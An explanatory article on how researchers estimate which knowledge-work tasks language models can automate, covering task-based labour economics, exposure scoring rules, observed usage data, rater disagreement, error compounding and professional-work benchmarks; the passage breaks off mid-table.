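# Which Knowledge-Work Tasks Language Models Can Automate, and Why Exposure Does Not Equal Job Loss

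## Jobs, tasks and what reasoning models changed

Knowledge work is paid work done mainly with information, such as keeping accounts, reviewing contracts, writing reports and answering customers. A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text how to produce new text. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, office workers have used these models for a growing part of their work. Economists disagree about how far this will reduce employment, but most treat a job as a set of tasks and expect machines to take over tasks more often than whole jobs.

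### The job as a set of tasks

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) take a "machine's-eye" view of work. They treat it as a series of tasks, such as performing a calculation, communicating information or resolving a discrepancy, and ask which of these a computer could perform. A computer can take over part of a job without doing everything the worker does. Their example is the cash machine, which replaced many of a bank teller's functions although it cannot verify a signature or make polite conversation.

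Forty years ago, accounting clerks recorded transactions, filed papers, added up columns, reconciled statements and compiled financial reports. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes how accounting software eliminated the filing and basic arithmetic, leaving clerks to spend more of their day on complex reconciliation and problem-solving. The number of clerks fell by 32%, but their wages rose by 39%.

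Autor, Levy and Murnane put the mechanism into a formula. They call a task "routine" if a machine can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules, and "nonroutine" if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them down. Output *Q* then depends on routine labour *R*, computer capital *C* and nonroutine labour *N*:

*Q* = (*R* + *C*)^(1−β) × *N*^β, with β between 0 and 1.

The plus sign means that a computer can replace routine labour unit for unit. The multiplication sign means that the firm still needs nonroutine labour, which is worth more when more routine work is done. Suppose β is one half and an office uses 4 units of each kind of labour and no computers, so that output is 4. If the office adds computers equal to 12 units of routine labour, output rises to 8. A little extra nonroutine work then adds twice as much output as it did before, while a little extra routine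 work adds half as much as it did before. Where one person does both kinds of work, as the accounting clerk did, computers make that person's routine work less valuable and their nonroutine work more valuable.

American data from 1960 to 1998 fit this account fairly well. Autor and colleagues found that routine labour declined from the 1970s and nonroutine labour rose, and that both shifts were concentrated in industries that computerised quickly. The same shifts were small in the 1960s, before most offices had computers. The researchers also estimated that almost half of the increase in demand for college graduates caused by these task changes came from changes within occupations that kept the same name, which a count of job titles would miss.

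### Four terms and four questions

*Automation* means a model does a task in place of a person. *Augmentation* means a person still does the task, but faster or better with the model's help. *Exposure* is the extent to which a model could do a job's tasks or greatly shorten them, whether or not anyone uses it that way. *Displacement* is the loss of a job, or of hiring that would have taken place, because machines do the work. The definition includes lost hiring because a firm that stops replacing retiring clerks ends up with fewer clerks without dismissing anyone.

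Exposure is the term readers most often misunderstand. The economist Alex Imas observes in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that people who hear a job is "80% exposed" picture 80% of it disappearing. He gives the example of a project manager who hands the time sheets, the logistics and some of the slides to a model. If the manager spends the hours saved on better ideas, the firm has more reason to keep that manager, and perhaps to pay more. But a job that consists of only two tasks disappears if a model does both.

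Four separate questions lie between a capable model and a harmed worker:

- Can a model do the task?
- Is the model cheaper than the worker, once the firm has counted the time people spend finding and repairing its errors?
- Does the job shrink as a result?
- Are people worse off?

Whether a model can do a task, whether using it saves money, and whether the firm then cuts jobs are separate questions. A model may draft a passable contract but save a law firm nothing if a lawyer has to reread every line. Even if it does save money, the firm may use the savings to take on more clients and keep all its staff.

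An occupation can also gain jobs while its wages fall, as happened to inventory clerks. Their work looked much like that of accounting clerks in 1980, and computers changed it just as thoroughly. Scanners and inventory systems automated the tracking and price calculations, leaving mainly counting and stocking. Employment of inventory clerks rose by 175% and their wages fell by 13%, whereas accounting clerks lost jobs but earned higher wages. Which occupation fared better therefore depends on whether one measures jobs or wages. In *Expertise*, the source of this comparison, Autor and Thompson attribute such differences to whether the remaining tasks require more expertise or less. Software is probably not the whole explanation for the inventory clerks, since online retail also created a boom in warehouse work during part of this period.

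### From written rules to learned behaviour

Until recently, almost all office software followed explicit instructions. A programmer had to specify what the machine should do in every contingency, which ruled out much ordinary work because people often cannot explain how they do it. Autor and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "We can know more than we can tell." In 2003 they could still list driving through city traffic and deciphering the handwriting on a personal cheque as tasks that programmed rules could not handle. They knew of software that learned to recognise patterns, but judged that it had played little part in the computer revolution up to then.

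Autor and Thompson distinguish modern AI, which learns inductively from examples, from earlier machines, which could only follow scripts that people had devised. Nobody can write complete rules for deciding whether a customer's letter is a complaint, or which clause of a lease should worry the tenant, but a language model trained on enough text can attempt both. The distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks used to mark the limit of what an office could automate, but it is therefore a much weaker guide now. However, when a rule-based program goes wrong, a programmer can usually find the line of code responsible, whereas a language model's mistakes can look plausible and appear where nobody thought to check.

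A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Developers start with problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass certain tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem. Training rewards the attempts that end in a correct answer, which makes the model more likely to produce similar steps in future. Because only the result has to be checked, people don't need to write out the correct steps.

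The other change happens when someone uses the model. A reasoning model uses more computation on each answer, producing a long stretch of working in which it may try an approach, find an error and start again. This is called inference-time scaling. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* defines it as a model generating and comparing multiple outcomes before selecting a final answer. The article summarises the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of general-purpose AI written with guidance from over 100 independent experts. The technique has brought its largest gains in mathematics, software engineering and science, where a computer can often check the answer, which it cannot do for much office work.

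An *agent* is a model that carries out a multi-step task by using files, software and other tools. The model writes a command, for instance to open a spreadsheet or search a mailbox. Ordinary software runs the command and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next command. This repeats until the work is finished or the model stops.

With a chat model, the accounting clerk pastes in two statements that disagree and gets suggestions as to why. An agent with access to the accounts can open both statements, find the unmatched payment, look up the invoice and draft a query to the supplier. This is reconciliation, which the older software left to the clerk. Agents have made it a candidate for automation, but how reliably they complete it needs to be tested.

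### The 47% estimate

In September 2013, nine years before ChatGPT, Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. Their estimate became the best-known number in this field.

Frey and Osborne began with O\*NET, a database of occupations developed for the US Department of Labor. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the task descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each one 1 if they considered all of its tasks automatable with state-of-the-art equipment and plentiful data, and 0 if not. They then used a statistical model to estimate how these labels varied with nine features of the occupations, including manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and to calculate a probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. Occupations with a probability of 0.7 or above accounted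 for 47% of US employment.

The program reproduced the hand-made labels well, scoring 0.894 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This shows that the researchers' judgements followed a consistent pattern, but not that they were right, since the labels were expert opinions about what machines could do, not records of machines replacing workers.

Osborne and Frey (2018) wrote in *Automation and the future of work* that their study "wasn't even a prediction" and did not address the pace of automation. Many readers have nevertheless taken the number for a forecast of job losses. ITIF's *Oops* (2022), a critical piece from a Washington think tank, describes it as an estimate that 47% of US jobs "would likely be eliminated" over 20 years.

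They have a good case on the first point. Their 2013 analysis covered only the substitution effect, meaning the work that machines could take from people, and they declined to forecast how the mix of occupations would change. Their defence on pace is weaker, and readers had some reason to take the paper as a forecast. They wrote of "perhaps a decade or two", suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, and called the bulk of office and administrative support workers "likely to be substituted by computer capital".

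American employers had 136.3 million people on their payrolls in September 2013, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employees on nonfarm payrolls by industry sector and selected industry detail* (2013). By October 2026 they had 159.3 million, or 17% more, according to *Quick Reference Tables Employment and Nonfarm Aggregate Hours* from FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' database. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, but unemployment was 4%, according to the Associated Press' *November jobs report* (2026). These figures rule out the apocalyptic reading so far, but they are a poor test of the estimate itself, because the population also grew and the two decades from 2013 don't end until 2033.

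Comparing occupations is more informative. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tracked 21 countries from 2012 to 2019, and employment grew in all of them. Its paper *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* reports growth of 6% in high-risk jobs and 18% in low-risk jobs. The risk scores came from a method developed after Frey and Osborne's. According to another OECD paper, this later method put only 14% of jobs at high risk on average, and 10% in the United States.

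*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) compares the original scores with employment data for 70 US occupations from 2019 to 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3% in the high-risk group and 6% in the moderate-risk group, and rose by 8% in the low-risk group. The scores therefore carried some information about which occupations would do badly, but they were nearly useless as forecasts for any single occupation. Telemarketers, down 51%, and fashion models, up 131%, were both in the high-risk group. The averages are also fragile because each occupation counts equally, whatever its size. Without fashion models, the high-risk group's average fall would be about 6%. The period also includes the pandemic, and Broady, Dunson and Barr do not claim that automation caused any of these changes.

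Language models have since changed the ranking. Frey and Osborne gave writers and authors a 3.8% probability of computerisation and mathematicians 4.7%, because they did not expect engineers to automate originality soon. Broady and colleagues list both among the occupations to which current AI is most applicable. Yet employment of writers and authors rose by 4% between 2019 and 2024, while employment of mathematicians fell by 16%.

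Judging an occupation from its tasks therefore takes several steps. An analyst first scores the tasks, tests which of them models can complete, and compares the model's full cost with the worker's. The analyst then works out what is left of the job and how much more of its output customers will buy at a lower price, and checks the resulting prediction against data on hiring, employment and pay. The last step is to estimate what displaced workers lose and who receives the gains.

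## Scoring how exposed an occupation's tasks are

An exposure score is a weighted average. A researcher takes a list of the tasks in an occupation, has a rater score each task between 0 and 1 by a written rule, and averages the scores, giving more weight to the tasks that matter most or take the most time:

*exposure* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

Here *s* is a task's score and *w* is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. The result depends heavily on the task list, the scoring rule, the rater and the weights.

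The list usually comes from O\*NET, the database that Frey and Osborne used. O\*NET describes each occupation in about 20 short statements, such as that a casino cage worker cashes cheques and processes credit card advances. It also includes ratings by workers and occupational experts of how often people do each task and how important it is, which researchers can turn into weights.

### The rule of 2023

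Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, wrote the scoring rule that most later studies have borrowed. Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and Pamela Mishkin worked at OpenAI, and Daniel Rock at the University of Pennsylvania. They put each O\*NET task into one of three classes:

- **E0, no exposure.** The model saves little or no time at equal quality, or makes the result worse.
- **E1, direct exposure.** A person using the model through ChatGPT or a similar page could cut the time for the task by at least 50%.
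- **E2, exposure with added software.** The model alone could not cut the time by half, but software built on top of it could.

Quality is equal if the recipient would not notice or care that a model had helped. Tasks that depend on handling images had their own label, which the researchers merged with E2 for the analysis.

An E1 task scores 1, an E2 task scores 0.5 and an E0 task scores 0. The half point reflects the extra investment the software would need. Tasks that O\*NET marks as "core" have twice the weight of "supplemental" ones. Suppose a job has two core tasks, one E1 and one E2, and a supplemental task that is E0. The weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so the job's exposure is (0.4 × 1) + (0.4 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.6, or 60%.

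By this scoring, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. These figures reflect what raters expected of models in early 2023, when ChatGPT still ran on the GPT-3.5 family. Eloundou and colleagues did not predict how fast anyone would adopt the technology.

What "half of their tasks" means also depends on how tasks that need additional software (E2) are counted. Each counts as half a task, so an occupation made up entirely of E2 tasks scores exactly 50%, even though a chat model alone is not enough for any of them. By the human raters' labels, the share of workers in occupations with more than half their tasks exposed is 3% if E2 tasks count as unexposed and 49% if they count in full. The version of *GPTs are GPTs* published in *Science* in 2024 gives a similar range, from 1.8% of jobs with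 the model alone to just over 46% with added software.

Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary" but explain that raters found it easy to apply. They also set it high because they guessed that real savings would fall short of the estimates. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) uses a saving of 25% instead. By that rule, 94% of British jobs had some exposure in 2023/24, but only 13% scored above half and none was fully exposed. A lower threshold counts more tasks as exposed, and the British index also uses different task data, so the gap between the two countries' numbers is not evidence that their workforces differ.

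The way tasks are weighted can also distort an occupation's score. Eloundou and colleagues noticed that barbers had reasonably high exposure when they ignored how important each task was to the job. Presumably a barber's few desk tasks then counted for almost as much as cutting hair.

### Credit for software that does not exist yet

The half point for E2 matters more than any other number in the rule. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, counted the workers in highly exposed occupations again, changing only that number. They did this for GPT-4's 2023 labels and for new labels from seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. The table shows how many million US workers are in occupations with exposure above 50%.

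| Score for a task that needs added software | Labels from 2023 | Labels from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 |
| 0.5 (the usual choice) | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 |

With the 2023 labels, the count of exposed workers rises more than thirteenfold, even though no one's beliefs about AI have changed. The count changes less with the newer labels because the seven models put between 12% and 24% of tasks in the software-dependent class, while GPT-4 put 41% there. Which set of labels gives the higher count therefore depends on the row.

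Mouchel and colleagues argue that data can't settle how much credit to give, because that depends on what the index is for. A government planning ten years of retraining might reasonably give full credit, and a firm deciding on next month's staffing might give none. But the question stops mattering for some tasks as developers build the software. In the 2026 version of the rule, the model "alone" is an agent that can browse the web and work in ordinary office programs with the worker's own login. A task that needed added software in 2023 can therefore be directly exposed today.

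### Possible use and recorded use

All the scores so far describe possible use. In March 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a measure that also draws on records of how people use them. Its economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory call this measure *observed exposure*, which counts exposure only where records show that people use a model for the task at work. They calculate it in four steps.

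1. Software matches anonymised Claude conversations, and requests that companies' own programs send to Claude, to the tasks in O\*NET.
2. A task counts only if it turns up at least 100 times in work-related use and Eloundou and colleagues' data put it in E1 or E2.
3. A task that people hand over to Claude completely gets full weight. A task on which they only use Claude's help gets half weight, and mixed use falls in between.
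4. The task scores are averaged, with each task weighted by its share of working time. Claude itself supplies the estimates of time.

If a task takes up 30% of a job and people use Claude only as a helper, the task adds 15 percentage points to the job's observed exposure. Massenkoff and McCrory give such tasks half weight because a person still does the work, and they expect automation to affect jobs more than augmentation does. The 2023 rule uses a half weight for a different reason, to discount tasks that depend on software someone would have to build.

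Observed exposure is far below theoretical exposure. In computer and mathematical occupations, models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but observed Claude use covered only 33%. About 30% of US workers had no observed exposure at all. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rate authorising drug refills and passing prescriptions to pharmacies as fully exposed, and Anthropic agrees that a model could speed up this task, but its records contained no case of Claude doing it. Legal limits, special software and the need for a person to verify the result can all keep a feasible task out of the records.

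Anthropic expects observed exposure to grow until it covers the theoretical area. This forecast assumes that the 2023 labels were right about what is feasible, which Mouchel and colleagues give some reason to doubt. They tested how well the labels separated E1 and E2 tasks that had recorded Claude use from those that did not, and found a score of 0.543, where 0.5 is chance. E1 tasks account for 68% of all Claude use, but much of that may come from a few very popular tasks.

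Usage records also overrepresent the occupations that use the product most. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, compared Claude's records with the American workforce. Computer and mathematical occupations produced 32% of consumer conversations and 52% of enterprise use but make up 3.4% of employment. Food preparation workers produced 0.7% of conversations but make up 8.8% of employment. They then considered a hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund for the most exposed occupations. A ranking based on platform records would send 39% of the money to occupations that do not qualify once the records are reweighted to match the workforce.

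A low observed score can therefore mean that models are not useful for the work, that workers have no access to them, or that workers use a product whose traffic Anthropic never sees, as lawyers may with specialist legal software. Yin and Ogut add that chat records are better evidence of augmentation than of replacement, because a worker who has lost a job to a machine no longer appears in them.

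Observed exposure depends partly on theoretical exposure, so it is not an independent check on it. About 3% of recorded Claude use falls on tasks labeled infeasible in 2023, and the second step discards that use. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions and AI exposure, likewise rejects a hybrid score of this type as independent evidence of adoption because theoretical exposure is one of its inputs.

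### When raters disagree

Eloundou and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 assign the exposure labels, and the two agreed on about 66% of them. The people were mostly experienced annotators who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They knew the models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations, and they mostly did not know which occupations an activity belonged to when they labelled it. The researchers treated neither set of labels as the truth. Later studies have mostly reused GPT-4's labels, according to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*.

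In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) tested how much exposure scores depend on the model that assigns them. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 score the same tasks by the same rule, and compared the results with GPT-4's original labels. Agreement between models was as low as 57%, and average exposure ranged from 14% to 51%.

Accounts of the study differ on what that range measures. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin gives 14% to 51% as the share of occupations with "high direct exposure". Northwestern University, Yin's employer, gives it as the share of the average job's tasks in its article *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, and puts the share of high-risk occupations at 3% to 51%. The paper's abstract fits the university's reading, since it describes a 3.6-fold gap in mean exposure.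 On either reading, the result can more than triple depending on which model is used.

The gap can be even wider for a single occupation. The Financial Times reports that economists' exposure was 10% when scored with GPT-4, just over 50% with GPT-5 and 80% with Claude. Accountants rank high in exposure with Claude and much lower with Gemini.

The models seem to interpret the rule differently. Claude rated chief executives and factory supervisors as highly exposed, apparently on the assumption that AI tools can manage people, while Gemini gave the same jobs very low scores. Newer models may also give higher scores because they have learned about newer abilities, which would make the higher scores partly an improvement. GPT-5 rated jobs as about twice as exposed as GPT-4 had, but Gemini 2.5, which is also newer than GPT-4, gave the lowest scores of all. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and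 colleagues, 2026) points out that the disagreements in Yin's data are largest for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. The models agree far more about purely physical and purely linguistic work, where most people could guess the exposure without an index.

A more detailed rule can help raters agree. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) rate how feasible it would be to train a model on a task by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward method behind reasoning models. Their raters first give zero to any task that needs a body. They then score the remaining tasks from 1 to 10 on eight criteria, such as whether a computer can verify the result and whether software can simulate the setting. Three recent models applying this rule ranked occupations almost identically, with correlations of about 0.97 between the main model and each of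 the others. This agreement is encouraging, but Frey and Osborne's labels were also consistent, and the raters could still share the same mistakes. The index also measures something different from Eloundou's.

To improve the evidence behind the labels, Mouchel and colleagues gave seven models news reports and research abstracts relevant to each task. The models split the task into steps and labelled it by the step that takes up most of the time. A job therefore scores low if its slowest part is physical or face-to-face, even if a model could write up the notes. In a version tuned to match recorded Claude use, exposure fell from 96% to 21% for court reporters and from 48% to 5% for general paediatricians. It rose from 53% to 86% for paralegals and from 50% to 89% for market research analysts. However, the seven models are much smaller than the frontier systems they were judging, and no outside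 experts checked their labels. The tuning also skews the index towards the occupations of Claude's users. Only 0.5% of the lowest-paid fifth of workers are in occupations above 50% exposure on the tuned index, compared with 4.7% on the 2023 labels.

The following table shows occupations that score high and low on each measure. The low examples for the 2023 scores come from Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

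| Measure | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues, human raters | Survey researchers (84.4%), writers and authors (82.5%), interpreters and translators (82.4%) | Cooks, carpenters, motorcycle mechanics |
| Eloundou and colleagues, GPT-4 | Mathematicians (100%), blockchain engineers (97.1%), court reporters (96.4%) | Also mainly manual occupations |
| Anthropic, observed exposure | Computer programmers (75%), customer service representatives, data entry keyers (67%) | Cooks, lifeguards, bartenders (all 0%) |
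| Mouchel and colleagues, tuned index | Market research analysts (89%), paralegals (86%) | General paediatricians (5%), court reporters (21%) |
| Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, ease of training | Data entry keyers, proofreaders, payroll clerks (75 to 76 out of 100) | Dishwashers, housekeeping cleaners, stonemasons (all 0) |

Manual work scores low under every method. The rankings differ much more among the highest-scoring occupations, where most knowledge workers would look for their own jobs. The human raters and GPT-4 applied nearly the same rule to the same database, yet their five highest-scoring occupations had none in common. Court reporters rank near the top under one method and near the bottom under another.

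### Old lists and separate tasks

Researchers still use the 2023 labels, although models have changed a great deal since. Lund and colleagues, at the research arm of the AI company Cohere, found studies from 2024 to 2026 that rely on the labels, including work on Denmark and Britain. Researchers there first have to match American occupations to their own country's categories, and the Danish study could cover only occupations with a clean match. O\*NET also has no separate category for data workers, who label and sort the material AI companies use to train their models.

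The list of tasks also changes slowly. O\*NET's August 2026 release included new task ratings for 205 of its more than 900 occupations and "emerging tasks" for 49 (*What's New?*, 2026). If office workers start spending much of their day checking what AI agents did, O\*NET may not list that work for some time, and an index built on the old list would measure exposure for the job as it was before.

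Adding up task scores also treats each task as independent. In real jobs, one task often prepares the way for the next, which affects what is left of the job when a model takes over part of it. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that if a list of tasks does not properly represent how people work, their analysis "would largely be invalidated".

### A worked example: 100 contract reviewers

The following office is invented. It employs 100 contract reviewers, who each work 40 hours a week and divide their time as follows.

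| Task | Hours per week | Share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and summarising contracts | 10 | 25% |
| Drafting | 8 | 20% |
| Analysing how clauses interact | 10 | 25% |
| Talking with clients | 8 | 20% |
| Deciding and signing off | 4 | 10% |

The weights are shares of working time. To keep the example simple, a task scores 1 if a model could cut the time it takes by at least half at equal quality, and 0 if not.

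Suppose the rater first considers an ordinary chat model and gives a 1 only to reading and drafting. Exposure is then (10 + 8) / 40 = 45%. Analysing how clauses interact is harder because it means following a chain from one clause to the next. One clause may cap what a supplier owes, another may lift the cap for certain losses, and a definition twenty pages earlier may determine which losses those are. Reasoning models attempt this kind of work. If the rater gives this task a 1 as well, exposure rises to (10 + 8 + 10) / 40 = 70%. Across the office, the exposed work grows from 1,800 to 2,800 of the 4,000 hours worked each week.

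The whole increase comes from a single label. Another rater might decide that the analysis needs added software to search the firm's earlier contracts. The task would then score 0.5 under the 2023 rule, and the office's exposure would be 57.5%, with no change in the reviewers or their contracts.

All 100 reviewers have the same mix of tasks, and each still spends 12 hours a week on clients and decisions that the rater considered out of reach. The 70% therefore does not mean that 70 of them will lose their jobs, or that each has a 70% chance of losing theirs.

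A task counts as exposed if a model could at least halve the time it takes, so a score of 70% does not mean that the office will save 70% of its working time. If the model cut each reviewer's 28 exposed hours in half, the reviewer would save 14 hours, or 35% of the week. The saving could be larger if the model cut the time by more than half, and it would be zero if the office never used the model.

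Even the 14-hour estimate depends on the labels being right. The rater read five short task descriptions and judged what a model could do with each task. Nobody has yet given a model one of the office's contracts and checked its analysis.

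## Finding which tasks a reasoning model can complete

Researchers have gone beyond exposure labels by giving models work from banking, law, accounting, software and freelance design and checking the output. The results seem to conflict. For example, Opus 5.5, a 2026 Anthropic model, scores 73.5% on one test of professional work and 12% on another. The way errors build up over a long task helps explain the gap.

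### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has *n* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake spoils the result. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing the whole task is

*P* = *p*ⁿ

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time. Raising its accuracy to 99% per step raises the completion rate to 82%.

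| Success at each step | 2 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 98% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 98% | 90% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 95% to 99% hardly changes the success rate on the two-step task, which the model usually completed anyway, but more than doubles it on the 20-step task. Better reasoning therefore improves results on long tasks first. Someone who uses a model only to shorten emails may notice no difference between this year's model and last year's, while a colleague who gave up on having it trace a definition through a long contract may find that it now works.

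The formula also gives the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of finishing. For a small error rate *e*, this is about 0.69/*e* steps, or 69 steps if the model makes a mistake on 1% of them. Halving the error rate doubles the length. But a 50% success rate is low for paid work. With the same 1% error rate, a firm that wants an 80% success rate can use the model only for tasks of up to about 22 steps, and one that wants 99% can use it only for single-step tasks.

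Real tasks differ from this arithmetic because a worker can catch a mistake before it does harm. If a model errs on 5% of steps but corrects four out of five of its errors, only 1% of steps stay wrong, and the 20-step task succeeds 82% of the time. Much of the advantage of reasoning models comes from correcting errors, and an agent that can run a calculation twice or test its own code has more chances to find them.

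Failures also tend to occur in the same attempt. A model that misreads the client's instruction at the start may get every later step wrong, while in another attempt it may get them all right. In the extreme case, where every step fails in the same one attempt out of twenty, the model completes the whole task 95% of the time, the same rate at which it gets each step right.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an online guide from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives an example of such clustering. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. If only the mixed third had those odds, and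 the other tasks followed METR's pattern, the figure would be about 63%. Running the model again therefore helps less than its average score suggests, and a firm needs to know which of its own tasks the model fails every time.

### How long a task models can finish

METR uses this relation between length and success to measure progress. A model's *time horizon* is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR pays skilled people to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times their successful attempts. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon measures how difficult a task the model can complete, not how long the model takes. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks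 they complete.

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), when the best models had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The paper attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning, as one would expect from the arithmetic. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by a METR employee, gives horizons of about five hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months later.

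The second figure has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has few tasks that long, and for some of them it has to estimate how long a person would take. Since May 2026 it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time also depends on the period measured. The 2025 paper estimated about seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration from 2024, while *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains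 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying an MIT Technology Review report, gives four months.

The same proportional increase in task length can also add different amounts of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

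METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and a computer can score the results, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a day and a half of an office worker's job. METR compares the tasks to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in that time, without the knowledge an experienced colleague would have. Agents do worse on messier tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in the original research, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messiest half of the longer tasks, a result that received little attention. Those models are old now, but newer ones still do worse on messy work than on tidy work.

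*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's latest results, which cover much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker where the work needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

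Companies' own records also suggest shorter horizons in daily work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from general benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google report for their internal research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR did not measure the extrapolated horizons. But the gap is still too large to justify applying a software benchmark directly to an occupation.

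### Tests built from professional work

OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to cover more of the economy. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, and other professionals compare a model's output with a person's without knowing which is which. In 2025 the best models were approaching the experts in quality and improving roughly linearly over time. They did better with more background information or more reasoning effort.

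AI companies still report GDPval results when they release a model. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that this is a mistake, because OpenAI designed the tasks before agents were in wide use, so the tasks are too easy for today's best models. This is a good reason not to rank those models by GDPval, but it matters less for judging an occupation, because workers in it need to know which tasks every leading model does well.

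APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, tests agents on investment banking, corporate law and management consulting tasks that take professionals several hours. The agents work across documents, spreadsheets and other programs in Google's office software. By late September 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* ranked Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 first, at 75.5%, with Opus 5.5 just behind. The difference was well within the margin of error of about five points. On Mercor's separate accounting test, the best score was 61.8%.

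GDPx is much harder. The research firm SemiAnalysis and 14 specialist partners wrote its 206 tasks, which come from 11 fields, including law, finance, chip design, biology and software engineering. When the test came out at the start of November 2026, the best score was 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 26, OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 16.4%.

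The Remote Labor Index tests models on 240 projects that clients had paid for, collected from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), and the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports its design and July 2026 results in *AI打工大排行* (2026). A typical project took a professional 11.5 hours, and together the projects were worth more than $144,000. The model receives the client's brief and files, and human reviewers compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

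The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In July 2026, Fable 5 completed 16.1%, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some of this progress came from changes to the setup. A second agent now played a demanding client, opened the files and sent faulty work back, and Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, while the others had $50. Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the projects, but it would still have come first, with 14.6%, if it had failed all the rest.

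This result applies more to designers than to lawyers, since the projects include 3D modelling, architecture, video and audio. Projects that took people longer were not reliably harder for models, whereas longer programming tasks are. Calculations based on the number of steps therefore work best for comparing tasks of the same kind.

No such evidence exists for most occupations. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to O\*NET and found that they covered 924 of its 18,797 tasks. Coverage was good for computer and legal occupations and poor for teachers and health professionals. The lack of a benchmark for a task is not evidence that a model can or cannot do it.

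### Why the same model scores 73% and 12%

Three models appear in both Mercor's September results and the list that SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* site showed in early November.

| Model | APEX-Agents | GDPx |
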